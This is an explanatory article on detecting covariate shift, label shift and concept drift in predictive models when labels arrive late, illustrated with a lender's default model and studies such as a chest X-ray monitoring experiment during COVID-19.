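# Detecting covariate shift and concept drift from input features when labels are missing or late

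## Models without prompt labels and the ways their data change

A predictive model learns from past cases with recorded inputs and true answers, then predicts the answers for new cases from their inputs alone. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and card companies use them to flag fraud. Customers, prices, laws and measuring instruments can change after the training data are collected, so a model can become less accurate even if nobody alters it. Statisticians and engineers call such changes *drift* or *shift*. The direct way to notice their effect is to compare predictions with the true answers, or *labels*. In many applications, labels arrive months late, and for some cases they never arrive. The inputs are available immediately, and many methods use them to detect early signs of drift.

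The example throughout is a lender that makes one-year loans. For each application, the lender records *features*, written X: income, debt relative to income, credit score, type of employment, and amount requested. The answer Y is 1 if the borrower defaults within twelve months and 0 if the borrower repays. A model trained on earlier loans estimates the probability of default from X, and the lender uses the estimate to approve or reject the application and to set the interest rate. In January the lender has the features of every January applicant, but it doesn't get the answers until the following January. Any monitor of the model's error rate is therefore a year late, and by then the lender has issued eleven more months of loans using the same model.

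### Why labels are late, costly or missing

How long a label takes to arrive depends mostly on what the model predicts. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, gives 12 to 36 months for consumer credit and 30 to 180 days for fraud, where the label depends on a dispute, a chargeback or an investigation. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives only several days for most card transactions, because by convention a payment counts as genuine if the cardholder has had time to complain and has not. The delay therefore depends partly on what the operator accepts as a label. The same paper gives months to years for insurance claims and years for some clinical outcomes. The range can be wide even within one industry. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, describes a lender there whose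 loans run from seven days to two years.

In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) point out that if the delay doesn't depend on the label's value, an error rate computed from late labels is out of date but not otherwise distorted. In lending, the delay does depend on the label. A borrower who stops paying in the third month can be labeled a default then, while a good borrower can be labeled only at the end of the term. Six months after the January loans went out, every label the lender holds for them is a default, even if 93% of the borrowers will eventually repay. To keep the example simple, the lender counts no label before the twelve months are up.

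*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), written at American Express, describes labelling as slow, expensive and sometimes impossible. Where an operator can buy labels, the cleanest way to do so is a random audit. If the auditors choose cases purely at random, those cases represent the whole, and the only drawback is a smaller sample. For a lender, such an audit means lending money to people the model expects to default.

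Without such an audit, a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the term *selective labels* for answers that exist only for the cases a decision-maker accepted. Bail decisions also produce selective labels, because a judge can learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only by releasing them.

In credit data, most of the labels can be missing. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, assembled 390,644 applications to the American lending platform LendingClub from 2012. The platform issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected the other applications. About 46% of all applicants had a credit score below the platform's minimum of 660, and none of them received a loan, so the records hold no labels for that region of X. A German bank described in *The price of a weak shadow variable*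 (2026) accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of the accepted applicants, about 4%, defaulted. Because the bank had rejected the people it thought most likely to default, this rate is a poor guide to the default rate among all applicants.

Selection can also change which of two models looks better. Mansouri compared models by their average loss on the worst 5% of cases. On the issued loans, a logistic regression that gave defaults double weight had a lower loss than boosted decision trees (0.66 against 0.80). Mansouri then estimated the same quantity for all applicants, assuming that rejected people would have defaulted as often as accepted people with the same recorded features, and the boosted trees had the lower loss (0.73 against 0.81). These estimates rely heavily on extrapolation because many applicants had no accepted counterpart.

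Lenders have long used *reject inference* to fill in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants from the accepted cases. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind the method in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The *joint distribution* P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of features and answer. One can split it into factors in two ways:

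P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the first product, P(X) is the mix of applicants, and P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", is how likely an applicant with given features is to default. The model tries to learn this second factor. In the second product, P(Y) is the overall frequency of default, and P(X|Y) describes the features of defaulters and of repayers. Both products describe the same population, so a change in one factor usually changes others.

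Suppose the lender records a single feature, whether the applicant is salaried or self-employed, and gives everyone a loan. The first row below is the starting point, and each later row shows it with one change. The figures are invented.

| | Self-employed among applicants | Default rate, salaried | Default rate, self-employed | Default rate, everyone | Self-employed among defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
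| Training period | 20% | 5% | 15% | 7% | 43% |
| Covariate shift | 40% | 5% | 15% | 9% | 67% |
| Label shift | 22% | 10% | 28% | 14% | 43% |
| Concept drift | 20% | 10% | 15% | 11% | 27% |

*Covariate shift* means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The lender starts advertising to freelancers and the self-employed share of applicants doubles, but each kind of applicant is as risky as before. The default rate rises from 7% to 9% only because the mix of applicants has changed. If a model had correctly learned the default rate for each of the two groups, those rates would still be correct.

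*Label shift* means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a recession doubles the number of applicants who will default, but their applications look like those of earlier defaulters. The default rate within each group also changes, because label shift multiplies everyone's odds of default by the same factor (about 2.2 here). *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an epidemic, in which the disease causes the same symptoms as before but a person with those symptoms is more likely to have it.

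*Concept drift* means that P(Y|X) changes, whether or not P(X) does. For example, employers in the region cut working hours, and salaried applicants default twice as often, although they look no different on the form. P(X) has not changed, so the inputs alone cannot reveal the drift. The model still ranks applicants correctly, since the salaried remain the safer group, but the lender charges them for a 5% risk of default when the risk is now 10%. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) warns of this combination, in which the ranking stays intact but the predicted probabilities are no longer accurate.

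Under these definitions, label shift is normally also concept drift, because it changes P(Y|X). The exception is when the features completely determine the label. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that label shift and covariate shift can then both hold.

Whether to assume covariate shift or label shift depends on what causes what. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) repeats an earlier observation that covariate shift suits problems where the features cause the answer, and label shift suits problems where the answer causes the features, as diseases cause symptoms. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, doubt that real tasks fit neatly into these two groups. Loan files support their doubt because they can contain both kinds of feature. Income plausibly affects whether someone can repay, while a recently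 missed card payment is more like a symptom of existing financial trouble.

Real data seldom identify the type of change. In the LendingClub loans that Solozobov analysed, the yearly default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017. Such a rise is compatible with any of the three kinds of change, or a mixture, because every changed row of the table also has a higher overall default rate than the first row.

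### The same words for different things

Authors define these terms differently, which affects what a published result means. *A survey on concept drift adaptation*, by Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues, defines concept drift primarily as a change in the relation between inputs and target. The 2020 review *Learning under Concept Drift* applies the term to any change in P(X, Y), including pure covariate shift. Tan and colleagues also use this broader definition, and their method for detecting concept drift without labels tests whether P(X) is the same in two samples. A reader who assumes the narrower definition would think the method can detect changes in the relation between inputs and target, which it cannot.

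"Virtual drift" and "real drift" are also used inconsistently. Virtual drift usually means a change in P(X), and real drift a change in P(Y|X). Tan and colleagues use each term only when the other factor stays fixed, and call a change in both a mixture. Webb and colleagues allow the two to overlap and add the word "pure" when only one factor changes. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) counts label shift as a form of virtual drift. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) lists "sampling shift", "temporary drift" and "feature change" as synonyms for virtual drift, and "class drift", "concept shift" and "conditional change" as synonyms for real drift. Checking which factor changes is more reliable than going by the name. The neutral term *input drift* covers any change in P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes.

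### Outliers, and drift over time

Drift is a property of a population. One applicant who declares an income of four million is an outlier, and may be a typing error, but the applicants as a group have not changed. Conversely, the self-employed share can rise from 20% to 40% without any single application looking odd. Webb and colleagues assign outliers to a separate problem, anomaly detection. They place the *blip* between outliers and drift, and define it as a short run of cases from a different distribution, such as an online shop's sales on the Monday after Thanksgiving. A blip is a real change, but it ends before anyone could usefully retrain a model.

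Longer changes differ in how they unfold. *Sudden* drift replaces one distribution with another almost at once, as in a market crash, whereas a recession unfolds over months. Webb and colleagues let the application determine how short a change must be to count as sudden. *Gradual* drift proceeds in small steps and need not move steadily towards its end point. It can also be a changing mixture, in which old and new cases alternate and the new ones slowly replace the old. A change may also affect only part of the population. For example, a new kind of fraud alters P(Y|X) only for the transactions it involves.

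*Recurring* drift brings back a distribution seen earlier, as seasons do, though sources also disagree about whether seasonal change counts as drift. Webb and colleagues treat the seasonal cycle as a kind of drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) restricts drift to changes that nobody could foresee, which excludes a hot summer after a cold winter. If people borrow for different reasons before Christmas, the lender's December applications will differ from July's every year. Whether that difference sets off an alarm depends on which period the lender compares December with.

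### Two windows and a test

Most input monitoring compares two samples. The *reference window* holds past inputs that the operator considers normal, such as applications from the training period. The *current window* holds recent inputs, such as last month's applications.

Whether data count as changed depends on the reference they are compared with. Solozobov kept the 2008 loans as a fixed reference and compared each of the next ten years with them. One measure of input drift exceeded its alarm threshold in all ten years, and from 2012 onwards all four monitors in the study were in alarm every year. When a monitor is always in alarm, it can't signal further changes. A reference that moves along with the data avoids this problem but can miss slow change. For example, if the self-employed share rises by half a percentage point a month, neighbouring months always look alike, even though the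 share goes from 20% to 40% in forty months.

Both windows also have to contain the same kind of record. If the lender tightens its approval rule, the features of issued loans shift even if the applicants have not changed. Mansouri found a less obvious problem in the LendingClub files, where the amount field holds the sum requested for rejected applications but can hold a figure already reduced by the credit department for issued loans. Comparing amounts across the two files would therefore pick up a difference in how they were recorded.

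Two samples from the same population usually differ, so the operator needs a *two-sample test* to judge whether a difference is larger than chance alone would be likely to produce. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applications in the reference window come from self-employed people, compared with 240 of 1,000 in the current window, a gap of four percentage points. The test can pool all 2,000 applications, shuffle them, and split them into two new groups of 1,000, so that any gap between the groups is due to chance. Over many shuffles, about 3.5% produce a gap of four points or more in either direction. That fraction, 0.035, is the *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both windows came from the same distribution. The operator fixes a level in advance, often 0.05, and raises an alarm when the p-value falls below it.

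The p-value depends on the window size as well as the size of the change, so it does not measure how large the change is. It is also not the probability that nothing has changed. The same four-point gap has a p-value of about 0.6 with windows of 100 applications and less than one in a billion with windows of 10,000. The test cannot distinguish the gap from chance with the small windows, and with the large ones it would detect differences far too slight to matter to the lender.

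The test can raise an alarm when the distribution has not changed (a *false alarm*) or fail to raise one when it has (a *miss*). At a significance level of 0.05, a lender that tests one stable feature every month should expect a false alarm about every twenty months, and more often if it tests many features. If the window sizes stay the same, a stricter level gives fewer false alarms but more misses.

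A *harmless-drift alarm* correctly signals a change in the inputs when nothing needs repair. For example, the lender's new advertising may bring in more freelancers, and the model's estimates for them may be sound. Drift is *harmful* when it worsens a stated measure of the model's performance by more than a stated margin. Comparing inputs does not by itself measure performance.

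## What monitoring prediction error misses

An operator that receives labels can ignore the inputs and track the model's errors directly, as many classic drift detectors do. One of the most widely used is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). Each time a label arrives, DDM updates the error rate p over the i cases so far and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i), which measures how much p typically varies by chance. It stores the values p_min and s_min from the point where p + s was lowest. When p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, DDM issues a warning. At p_min + 3s_min, it declares drift and trains a new model on the cases that have arrived since the warning.

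Suppose the model got 100 of the lender's first 1,000 labelled loans wrong. Then s is about 0.95 percentage points, the warning level is 11.9% and the drift level is 12.8%. If the model now gets 20% of new loans wrong, p + s reaches the warning level after about 110 more labelled loans and the drift level after about 240.

Other detectors differ mainly in how they decide that the error has changed. The Page-Hinkley test subtracts the running average and a small tolerance from each new error, adds up the results, and raises an alarm when the sum has climbed a set distance above its lowest point. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which keeps a window of recent errors. If the window can be split into an older and a newer part whose averages differ by more than chance plausibly allows, ADWIN discards the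 older part. The window grows while the error is stable and shrinks after a change, so the user doesn't have to guess how fast changes will come.

When labels arrive promptly, these detectors can work very well. In one of the tests by Gama and colleagues, the two classes swapped places partway through the data. A decision tree ended with an error rate of 49% without DDM and 8% with it. On census data from a single date, where nothing should have drifted, DDM raised no alarm. In *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, Khan and Sadaoui (2026) list the direct link to predictive performance as an advantage of such detectors, and warn that detectors that compare distributions are more prone to false alarms.

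### Late and unrepresentative labels

DDM assumes that feedback follows each decision. At a lender that makes 1,000 loans a month, the 240 loans in the example are about a week of business. If labels arrive a year late, a better statistical test could save only part of that week. Until labels arrive for loans made after the change, the detector is still processing loans from before it, and its output looks normal. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* calls this a "blind period". In the simulations of *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), an error-based detector never raised an alarm within the test window when labels were a month or more late.

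*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* points out that the drift detectors DDM and ADWIN compute their statistics only from cases with verified labels. Any bias in which cases get labels therefore biases the measured error rate. If a lender rejects more of the doubtful applicants, who then never get labels, the measured error can fall even though the model has not improved.

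A sample designed to be representative can stop being representative when the population changes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical hospital that will not use a model if more than 10% of its alerts are false. Men make up 90% of the patients, so each month the staff check 90 men's cases and 10 women's. They find 7 false alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% in all. Later, women make up 90% of the patients. The staff still check 90 men and 10 women and still find 9%, but the true share of false alerts is now about 19%. (The paper prints 9.8% and 23%, which are the ratios of false alerts to correct ones.) The staff could have noticed the change from the patients' recorded sex, which needs no label, and redrawn the sample.

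Hospitals can also generate labels automatically by running software on doctors' notes. Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect these labels too. Earlier research found that clinical notes about obese patients are more negative in tone, so a rise in obese patients could make the automatic labels less accurate and hide a real change in the model's performance.

### A steady average over changing data

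Suppose that every label is prompt, complete and correct. The overall error rate can still conceal a change, because it is an average, and many different populations have the same average. Take a model that serves two groups, A and B:

| | Share of traffic, A / B | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% / 50% | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| After | 80% / 20% | 92.5% | 80% | 90% |

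Overall accuracy is 90% both before the change (0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 85) and after it (0.8 × 92.5 + 0.2 × 80), even though the model's error rate has risen from 5% to 7.5% in group A and from 15% to 20% in group B. Group A, where the model is more accurate, has grown from 50% to 80% of the traffic. That shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to 93%, but the lower accuracy within each group cancelled the gain.

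Adjusting DDM's thresholds would not help here. If the cases arrive in random order, each prediction has a 10% chance of being wrong both before and after the change, so the two sequences of errors are statistically identical. An input monitor could detect the new mix of traffic, but it could not show that accuracy had fallen within the groups. To detect that drop, the operator needs labels for each group separately.

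### Loss, the best model and drift

Operators also use the error rate to decide when to retrain, but it is an incomplete guide to that decision. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) examines when a change in error implies that a new model would do better. The paper uses the *loss*, the average penalty for a model's predictions, of which the error rate is one example. L₁(h) and L₂(h) are the losses of model h in an old and a new time window, and L₁* and L₂* are the lowest losses that any model of the chosen type can reach in those windows.

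An error monitor checks whether the loss of a model h that was close to the best in the old window has risen by more than some positive margin C, that is, whether L₂(h) > L₁(h) + C. The decision to retrain depends instead on whether a model trained on the old window has a higher loss *in the new window* than one trained on new data. Hinder and colleagues prove that the two conditions coincide if the best achievable loss stays constant (L₁* = L₂*) and the training method gets arbitrarily close to the best model given enough data. This result justifies the common practice of retraining when the error rises.

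If the best achievable loss changes, the equivalence can fail in either direction. A model that was the best and no longer is must show a higher loss, but only if the task has not become easier. Conversely, a higher loss proves that the model is no longer the best only if the task has not become harder. The paper gives a toy counterexample for each case:

- The model predicts every label correctly. Then noise flips a third of the labels at random. The error rate jumps from 0 to 1/3, but no other model could do better, so retraining is useless.
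- A model must separate two classes with a single cut-off on one feature. At first a quarter of the cases belong to each class at the value 0, so even the best cut-off gets a quarter of all cases wrong. Later the positive cases at 0 move to 0.5. The old cut-off still gets a quarter wrong, while a new one at 0.25 would get everything right.

P(X) stays the same in the first example, so an input monitor would have nothing to detect. In the second, P(X) changes but the error rate does not, so only an input monitor could detect the change.

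Hinder and colleagues prove that if a class of models can approximate any relation between inputs and answer, its best model under squared loss changes exactly when P(Y|X) changes. Covariate shift therefore doesn't change the best decision tree or nearest-neighbour model, but it can change the best linear model. Suppose a case is positive when two features have the same sign. If the old window contains only cases where the first feature is negative, the best linear rule is "positive when the second feature is negative". If the new window contains only cases where the first feature is positive, the best linear rule becomes "positive when the second feature is positive", although P(Y|X) hasn't changed.

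These theorems concern the best possible models and very large samples. The paper's experiments, with eight kinds of model on eleven datasets, show that trained models are less robust. Covariate shift alone significantly lowered accuracy for every model on every dataset, except for the perceptron and the linear support vector machine on one dataset. Accuracy fell even for decision trees, which in theory do not need to change under covariate shift. A tree can only learn about regions where it has training cases, so its predictions elsewhere may be poor even if the true relation between features and label is the same everywhere.

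In a later survey, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) call the connection between loss, model adaptation and changes in P(Y|X) "rather vague" and heavily dependent on the model and the set-up. They consider the loss a reasonable guide to when a model needs updating, but generally unsuitable for detecting whether the monitored process has changed.

### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

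Kore and colleagues compared the two kinds of monitoring on hospital data. They collected 239,235 frontal chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They tested a neural network that predicts 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The network had already been trained on another collection of X-rays, and they trained it further on 10,000 local images from the first half of 2016. For labels, they used a program that extracts the same 14 findings from radiologists' reports.

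Three detectors compared a reference sample with a current sample without using labels. The first passed each X-ray through an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and kept the 512 numbers of the compressed version. The second, black box shift detection, used only the model's 14 output probabilities. The third, a combined detector, joined the two sets of numbers. Each detector measured the distance between the two samples with the maximum mean discrepancy and obtained a p-value by permutation, with 0.05 as the threshold. The main measure of the model's performance was the *AUROC*, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with a finding than to a random image without it, averaged over the findings.

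COVID-19 changed the images from March 2020, as hazy patches in both lungs went from uncommon to frequent and fewer people came to hospital with other illnesses. The researchers compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between them, and used longer periods when there were too few patients. The AUROC hardly changed during the first wave, but the combined detector detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave after a delay.

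The AUROC thus didn't reflect a change that was obvious to radiologists. But the result isn't evidence that the model harmed patients or that it was safe. COVID-19 isn't one of the 14 findings, so the model could fail to identify it without any effect on its AUROC. The labels also came from reports written during the pandemic, and the authors warn that automatic labels can drift.

Next, the researchers created shifts of known size. They compared a reference sample of 4,000 images with current samples of 4,000 in which an extra 5% to 50% of the images came from one category of patient, defined by sex, age, hospital site, intensive care, or inpatient status. They drew ten samples at each size. The AUROC was fairly stable under most of these shifts too, while the input detectors became more likely to raise an alarm as the shift grew. The combined detector was usually the most sensitive, followed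 closely by the detector that used only the model's outputs.

Sensitivity varied widely between categories. The combined detector caught the change when an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 were added, but for patients over 65 it did so only when an extra 30% were added. Part of this gap is probably due to the groups' different sizes. Patients aged 18 to 35 made up only 6% of all patients, so an extra 5% nearly doubled their share, to about 11%. Patients over 65 made up 62%, so an extra 30% raised their share only to about 73%. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors picked up additional inpatients (57% of patients) more easily than additional outpatients (19%). Kore and colleagues could not explain the differences, and they worry that detectors with such uneven sensitivity may overlook drift that affects particular groups.

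Sample size mattered just as much. When the researchers added men, the combined detector's p-value never fell below 0.1 with samples of 500, even at the largest shift. With samples of 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once the extra share of men reached 40%. COVID-19 must have changed the images considerably, since the detector picked it up with only 500 images in each sample. A large provider may take 4,000 chest X-rays within days, but a small one may need months, and by then the detector may no longer be faster than waiting for labels.

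The researchers also tested whether other performance measures would catch the shifts: precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct), recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds), the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities). The average of each measure changed by less than 3% when they added patients from one hospital site or the other. F1 scores for single findings changed more, but they were noisy, and tracking 14 of them is a lot to ask of hospital staff.

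The artificial shifts only changed the mix of patients from the same hospitals. A steady AUROC may mean that the model still worked well on the new mix, in which case the input detectors were flagging harmless drift.

### If the error has not moved, does the change matter?

An operator might reasonably ignore a change that doesn't affect prediction error. Gama and colleagues come close to this view in their survey, where they write that, from a predictive perspective, only changes that affect the prediction decision call for adaptation. Kore and colleagues also accept much of this view. They do not consider drift detection necessary for safety if labels are timely and perfect and performance holds steady. If performance visibly falls, they expect drift detection only to help explain the fall.

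So the objection holds when labels are prompt, correct and representative, and the performance measure covers everything the operator cares about. An online shop that learns within minutes whether a customer clicked, and cares only about the number of clicks, has little reason to worry about a shift that doesn't change its error rate. Most of the disagreement is about whether the performance measure covers everything the operator cares about.

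Overall error can hide changes in small groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) notes that performance seldom changes uniformly across subgroups. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* with a model that predicts income from census data. When they changed the incomes of women under 36 in private employment, about 10% of the population, accuracy for those women dropped sharply while overall accuracy barely moved. They then flipped labels within randomly chosen subgroups of various sizes and ran standard detectors on the overall error. DDM missed 25% of the changes, Page-Hinkley 26% and ADWIN 45%. Their own method, which tracks accuracy in each subgroup separately, missed 15%.

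This is a good argument against averages, but it doesn't by itself favour input monitoring, because the winning method used labels and the injected change left the inputs unchanged. The winning method also needs many labels. If a group makes up 2% of a lender's 1,000 monthly loans, the lender gets twenty labels a month for that group, a year late, which is too few to detect anything but a drastic change.

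The error rate can also stay the same when a model loses its calibration. A model is *calibrated* if, among the borrowers to whom it gives a 10% risk of default, about 10% do default. Suppose two equally large groups have predicted risks of 5% and 15%, and the model classes everyone as a repayer. Later the true risks become 8% and 12%. The error rate is 10% in both periods, but the lender now charges one group too little and the other too much. The AUROC depends only on how the scores are distributed within each class, so label shift leaves it unchanged even if the number of defaulters doubles. Again the remedy is a better measure computed from labels, but such a measure may still miss drift. In the X-ray study, the Brier score, which is sensitive to calibration, was not substantially better at revealing drift than the other measures. Kore and colleagues suggest that their model may have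 been poorly calibrated to begin with.

Accuracy can also stay flat while another property of a system deteriorates. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study of AI agents whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation windows while the diversity of their outputs fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level.

The stronger argument for monitoring inputs is that it can warn of later drops in accuracy. Khan and Sadaoui note that error-based detectors may miss drift that does not immediately affect performance. In the example with groups A and B, overall accuracy held at 90% only because 80% of the traffic now came from group A. If the mix returns to half and half, accuracy drops to 86.25%, and the error monitor makes the problem appear to start on the day the traffic changed back. An input alarm when the mix first shifted would have given the operator a reason to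 check each group then, but it would not have shown that anything was wrong, since the same alarm would have sounded if the model had been equally accurate in both groups. Where labels are slow or expensive, Kore and colleagues recommend using input drift alarms to decide when the hospital should pay for a new round of labelling.

Faults in the data are the clearest exception to the objection. Hinder and colleagues point out that drift can come from the sensors as well as from the process they measure, and that a faulty sensor needs replacing. The operator needs to know about such a fault even if it doesn't increase the model's error. Suppose a new version of the lender's application form starts recording monthly income in a field that used to hold annual income. A model that relies mostly on credit scores may make few extra mistakes. But the lender may also use that field to calculate how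 much each applicant can afford to borrow, and those calculations would now use one-twelfth of the applicant's annual income.

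## What inputs alone can and cannot reveal

An input monitor can catch the switch from annual to monthly income on the lender's form, because the typical figure drops sharply. But even with a better statistic or more applications, it can't catch the rise in defaults after employers cut working hours.

### Why a pure change in P(Y|X) is invisible

The argument takes four steps, and Solozobov gives it in much the same form:

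1. A monitor without labels computes some quantity T(X) from the inputs. T(X) can be the self-employed share, a distance between two windows, or the average output of a neural network.
2. The distribution of T(X) depends only on the formula for T and on P(X).
3. If P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, T(X) has the same distribution after the change as before it.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when T(X) crosses a threshold, so an alarm is exactly as likely after the change as before it.

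Using the deployed model's own scores doesn't avoid this limit. The model computes its scores from X, so its average score, its confidence and its disagreement with a second model are each still a T(X). Sanderink (2026) notes in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* that the same limit applies to monitors that accumulate evidence over many dates.

The argument requires the models to stay fixed, because a model retrained on recent labels would carry information about Y into its scores. It also requires P(X) to mean the distribution of the whole sample, including how the cases relate to each other. In Sanderink's work on stocks, each stock's features can keep their usual distribution while the stocks start to move together, and a monitor can detect that change.

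### A limit on false alarms and misses

P(X) often changes a little, and the *total variation distance* (TV) then measures how much a monitor can learn from the change. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any single event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

For a monitor, the relevant event is "the inputs set off the alarm". Before the change, its probability is the false-alarm rate, α. After the change, its probability is 1 − β, where β is the miss rate. These two probabilities can't differ by more than TV:

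(1 − β) − α ≤ TV, and therefore α + β ≥ 1 − TV

Here TV is the distance between the distributions of the whole sample before and after the change. Suppose the lender knows that 20% of its applicants used to be self-employed, and the share rises to 22%. The label shift in the earlier example produces roughly this rise, while the concept drift leaves the share at 20%.

| Change in self-employed share | Applications in the window | TV | Lowest possible α + β |
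|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 22% | 100 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 20% to 22% | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 20% to 22% | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None (concept drift only) | Any number | 0 | 1 |

With 1,000 applications, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate must miss the change at least 39% of the time, but with 10,000 it can make almost no errors. More data helps because each application carries a little information about the change. When the distance is zero, the applications carry no such information, and the lender could do equally well by ignoring them and sounding an alarm in a random 5% of months, which would miss the change 95% of the time.

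Sanderink expresses the same bound as a ceiling of ½(1 + TV) on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the two rates at which a monitor is right (1 − α and 1 − β). The ceiling is 50% when TV is zero. Sanderink doesn't present this zero case as new, since it was already in the drift literature. The new part concerns models that rank stocks. A main model ranks up to 100 AI-linked American stocks by expected return over the next 20 trading days, and a second model uses the features to predict the size of each stock's ranking error. Investors might hope that averaging these predicted errors over all the stocks would reveal the days when the whole ranking fails.

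The average mostly failed to separate bad days from good ones. Over 1,865 trading days, its AUROC was about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. In one 84-day stretch in early 2024, the AUROC was 0.75, but the inputs were also shifting then, so this result is consistent with the bound.

Sanderink also tried the method on photographs, where samples are much larger and the cases nearly independent. When noise, blur and similar damage degraded the images, the predicted error, averaged over 10,000 images, identified the batches on which a classifier had failed, with an AUROC of 0.955. When Sanderink changed the labels and left the images alone, the AUROC was exactly 0.500.

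Solozobov ran a similar check on 1.37 million LendingClub loans. In one scenario he flipped the default labels of 3% of the loans from 2009, rising to 25% of the loans from 2013 onwards, and left the features untouched. If the flips fell at random, the default rate for 2013 would have roughly doubled, from 16% to 33%. None of the label-free measures changed in any year. In two other scenarios he added identical noise to three features, and in one of these he also flipped up to 20% of the labels. The measures were the same in both. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* reports the same pattern for about 590,000 online payments, where the monitors detected every change to the features but missed all changes to the labels alone.

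These label-flipping results were certain in advance because the monitors never read the labels. Solozobov therefore calls his result a structural verification. It shows that no labels leaked into the software, but not how often real drift leaves the inputs unchanged.

### Changes in P(X) are detectable

Input drift is much easier to detect from inputs alone. In their survey, Hinder and colleagues treat the time of each observation, T, as one more variable. They show that a distribution drifts if and only if the data and T are statistically dependent, meaning that knowing when a case arrived gives you some information about its features.

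Suppose the lender pools 1,000 applications from the reference window with 1,000 from the current one. Self-employed people submitted 200 of the reference applications and 400 of the current ones. If features and time were independent, about half of the 600 self-employed applicants, or 300, would be in the current window. The extra 100 are evidence that the features depend on time. Any method that can guess an application's window from its features better than chance has detected drift. The drift may not show in any single feature. For example, incomes and requested amounts may keep their usual ranges while people on low incomes start asking for the larger sums.

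General statistical tests for independence can in principle detect any form of drift in P(X), under broad conditions and given enough data. As the table shows, detecting a small change can require a lot of data.

In the same framework, Hinder and colleagues equate concept drift with a dependence between Y and T among cases with the same X. An operator has X and T, which are enough to test for input drift, but testing for concept drift also requires the missing Y.

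Detecting a change in P(X) still leaves open how the model will perform on the new inputs. It might seem enough to assume covariate shift. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that it isn't. They study a learner that has labelled data from an old population and only unlabelled data from a new one, and they consider three assumptions:

- the inputs in the two populations are similar;
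- some model of the chosen type has a low error in both;
- P(Y|X) is the same in both, which is covariate shift.

If either of the first two assumptions fails, the others can't guarantee that any algorithm will learn the new task. A common remedy under covariate shift is to give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Ben David and colleagues construct pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, but this reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other.

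If LendingClub began lending to people below its old minimum credit score, it would have no past labels from which to learn their default rate, even if the rate at each score had not changed. For the same reason, accuracy estimates that assume covariate shift are less reliable for inputs unlike any in the labeled data.

Unlabelled data from the new population has some value here. Ben-David and Urner, in a 2012 follow-up, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings in which large numbers of unlabelled cases bring the number of labelled cases a learner needs down to the usual level. These settings require very strong assumptions about how the two populations are related.

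### Inferring concept drift from input drift

Nobody can test P(Y|X) without labels, so many methods for "unsupervised concept drift detection" rely on the assumption that input drift usually accompanies concept drift. *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (2021), an industry research report from Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, describes inference from the inputs as the best one can do without labels, and warns that it will both miss some concept drift and raise unnecessary alarms. How often the assumption holds depends on why the data change.

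The direction of cause and effect matters a great deal. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the process that turns a cause into an effect carries no information about how common each cause is. For instance, the way an illness produces a fever doesn't depend on how many people have the illness. From this assumption, the paper draws different conclusions for predicting effects from causes and predicting causes from effects.

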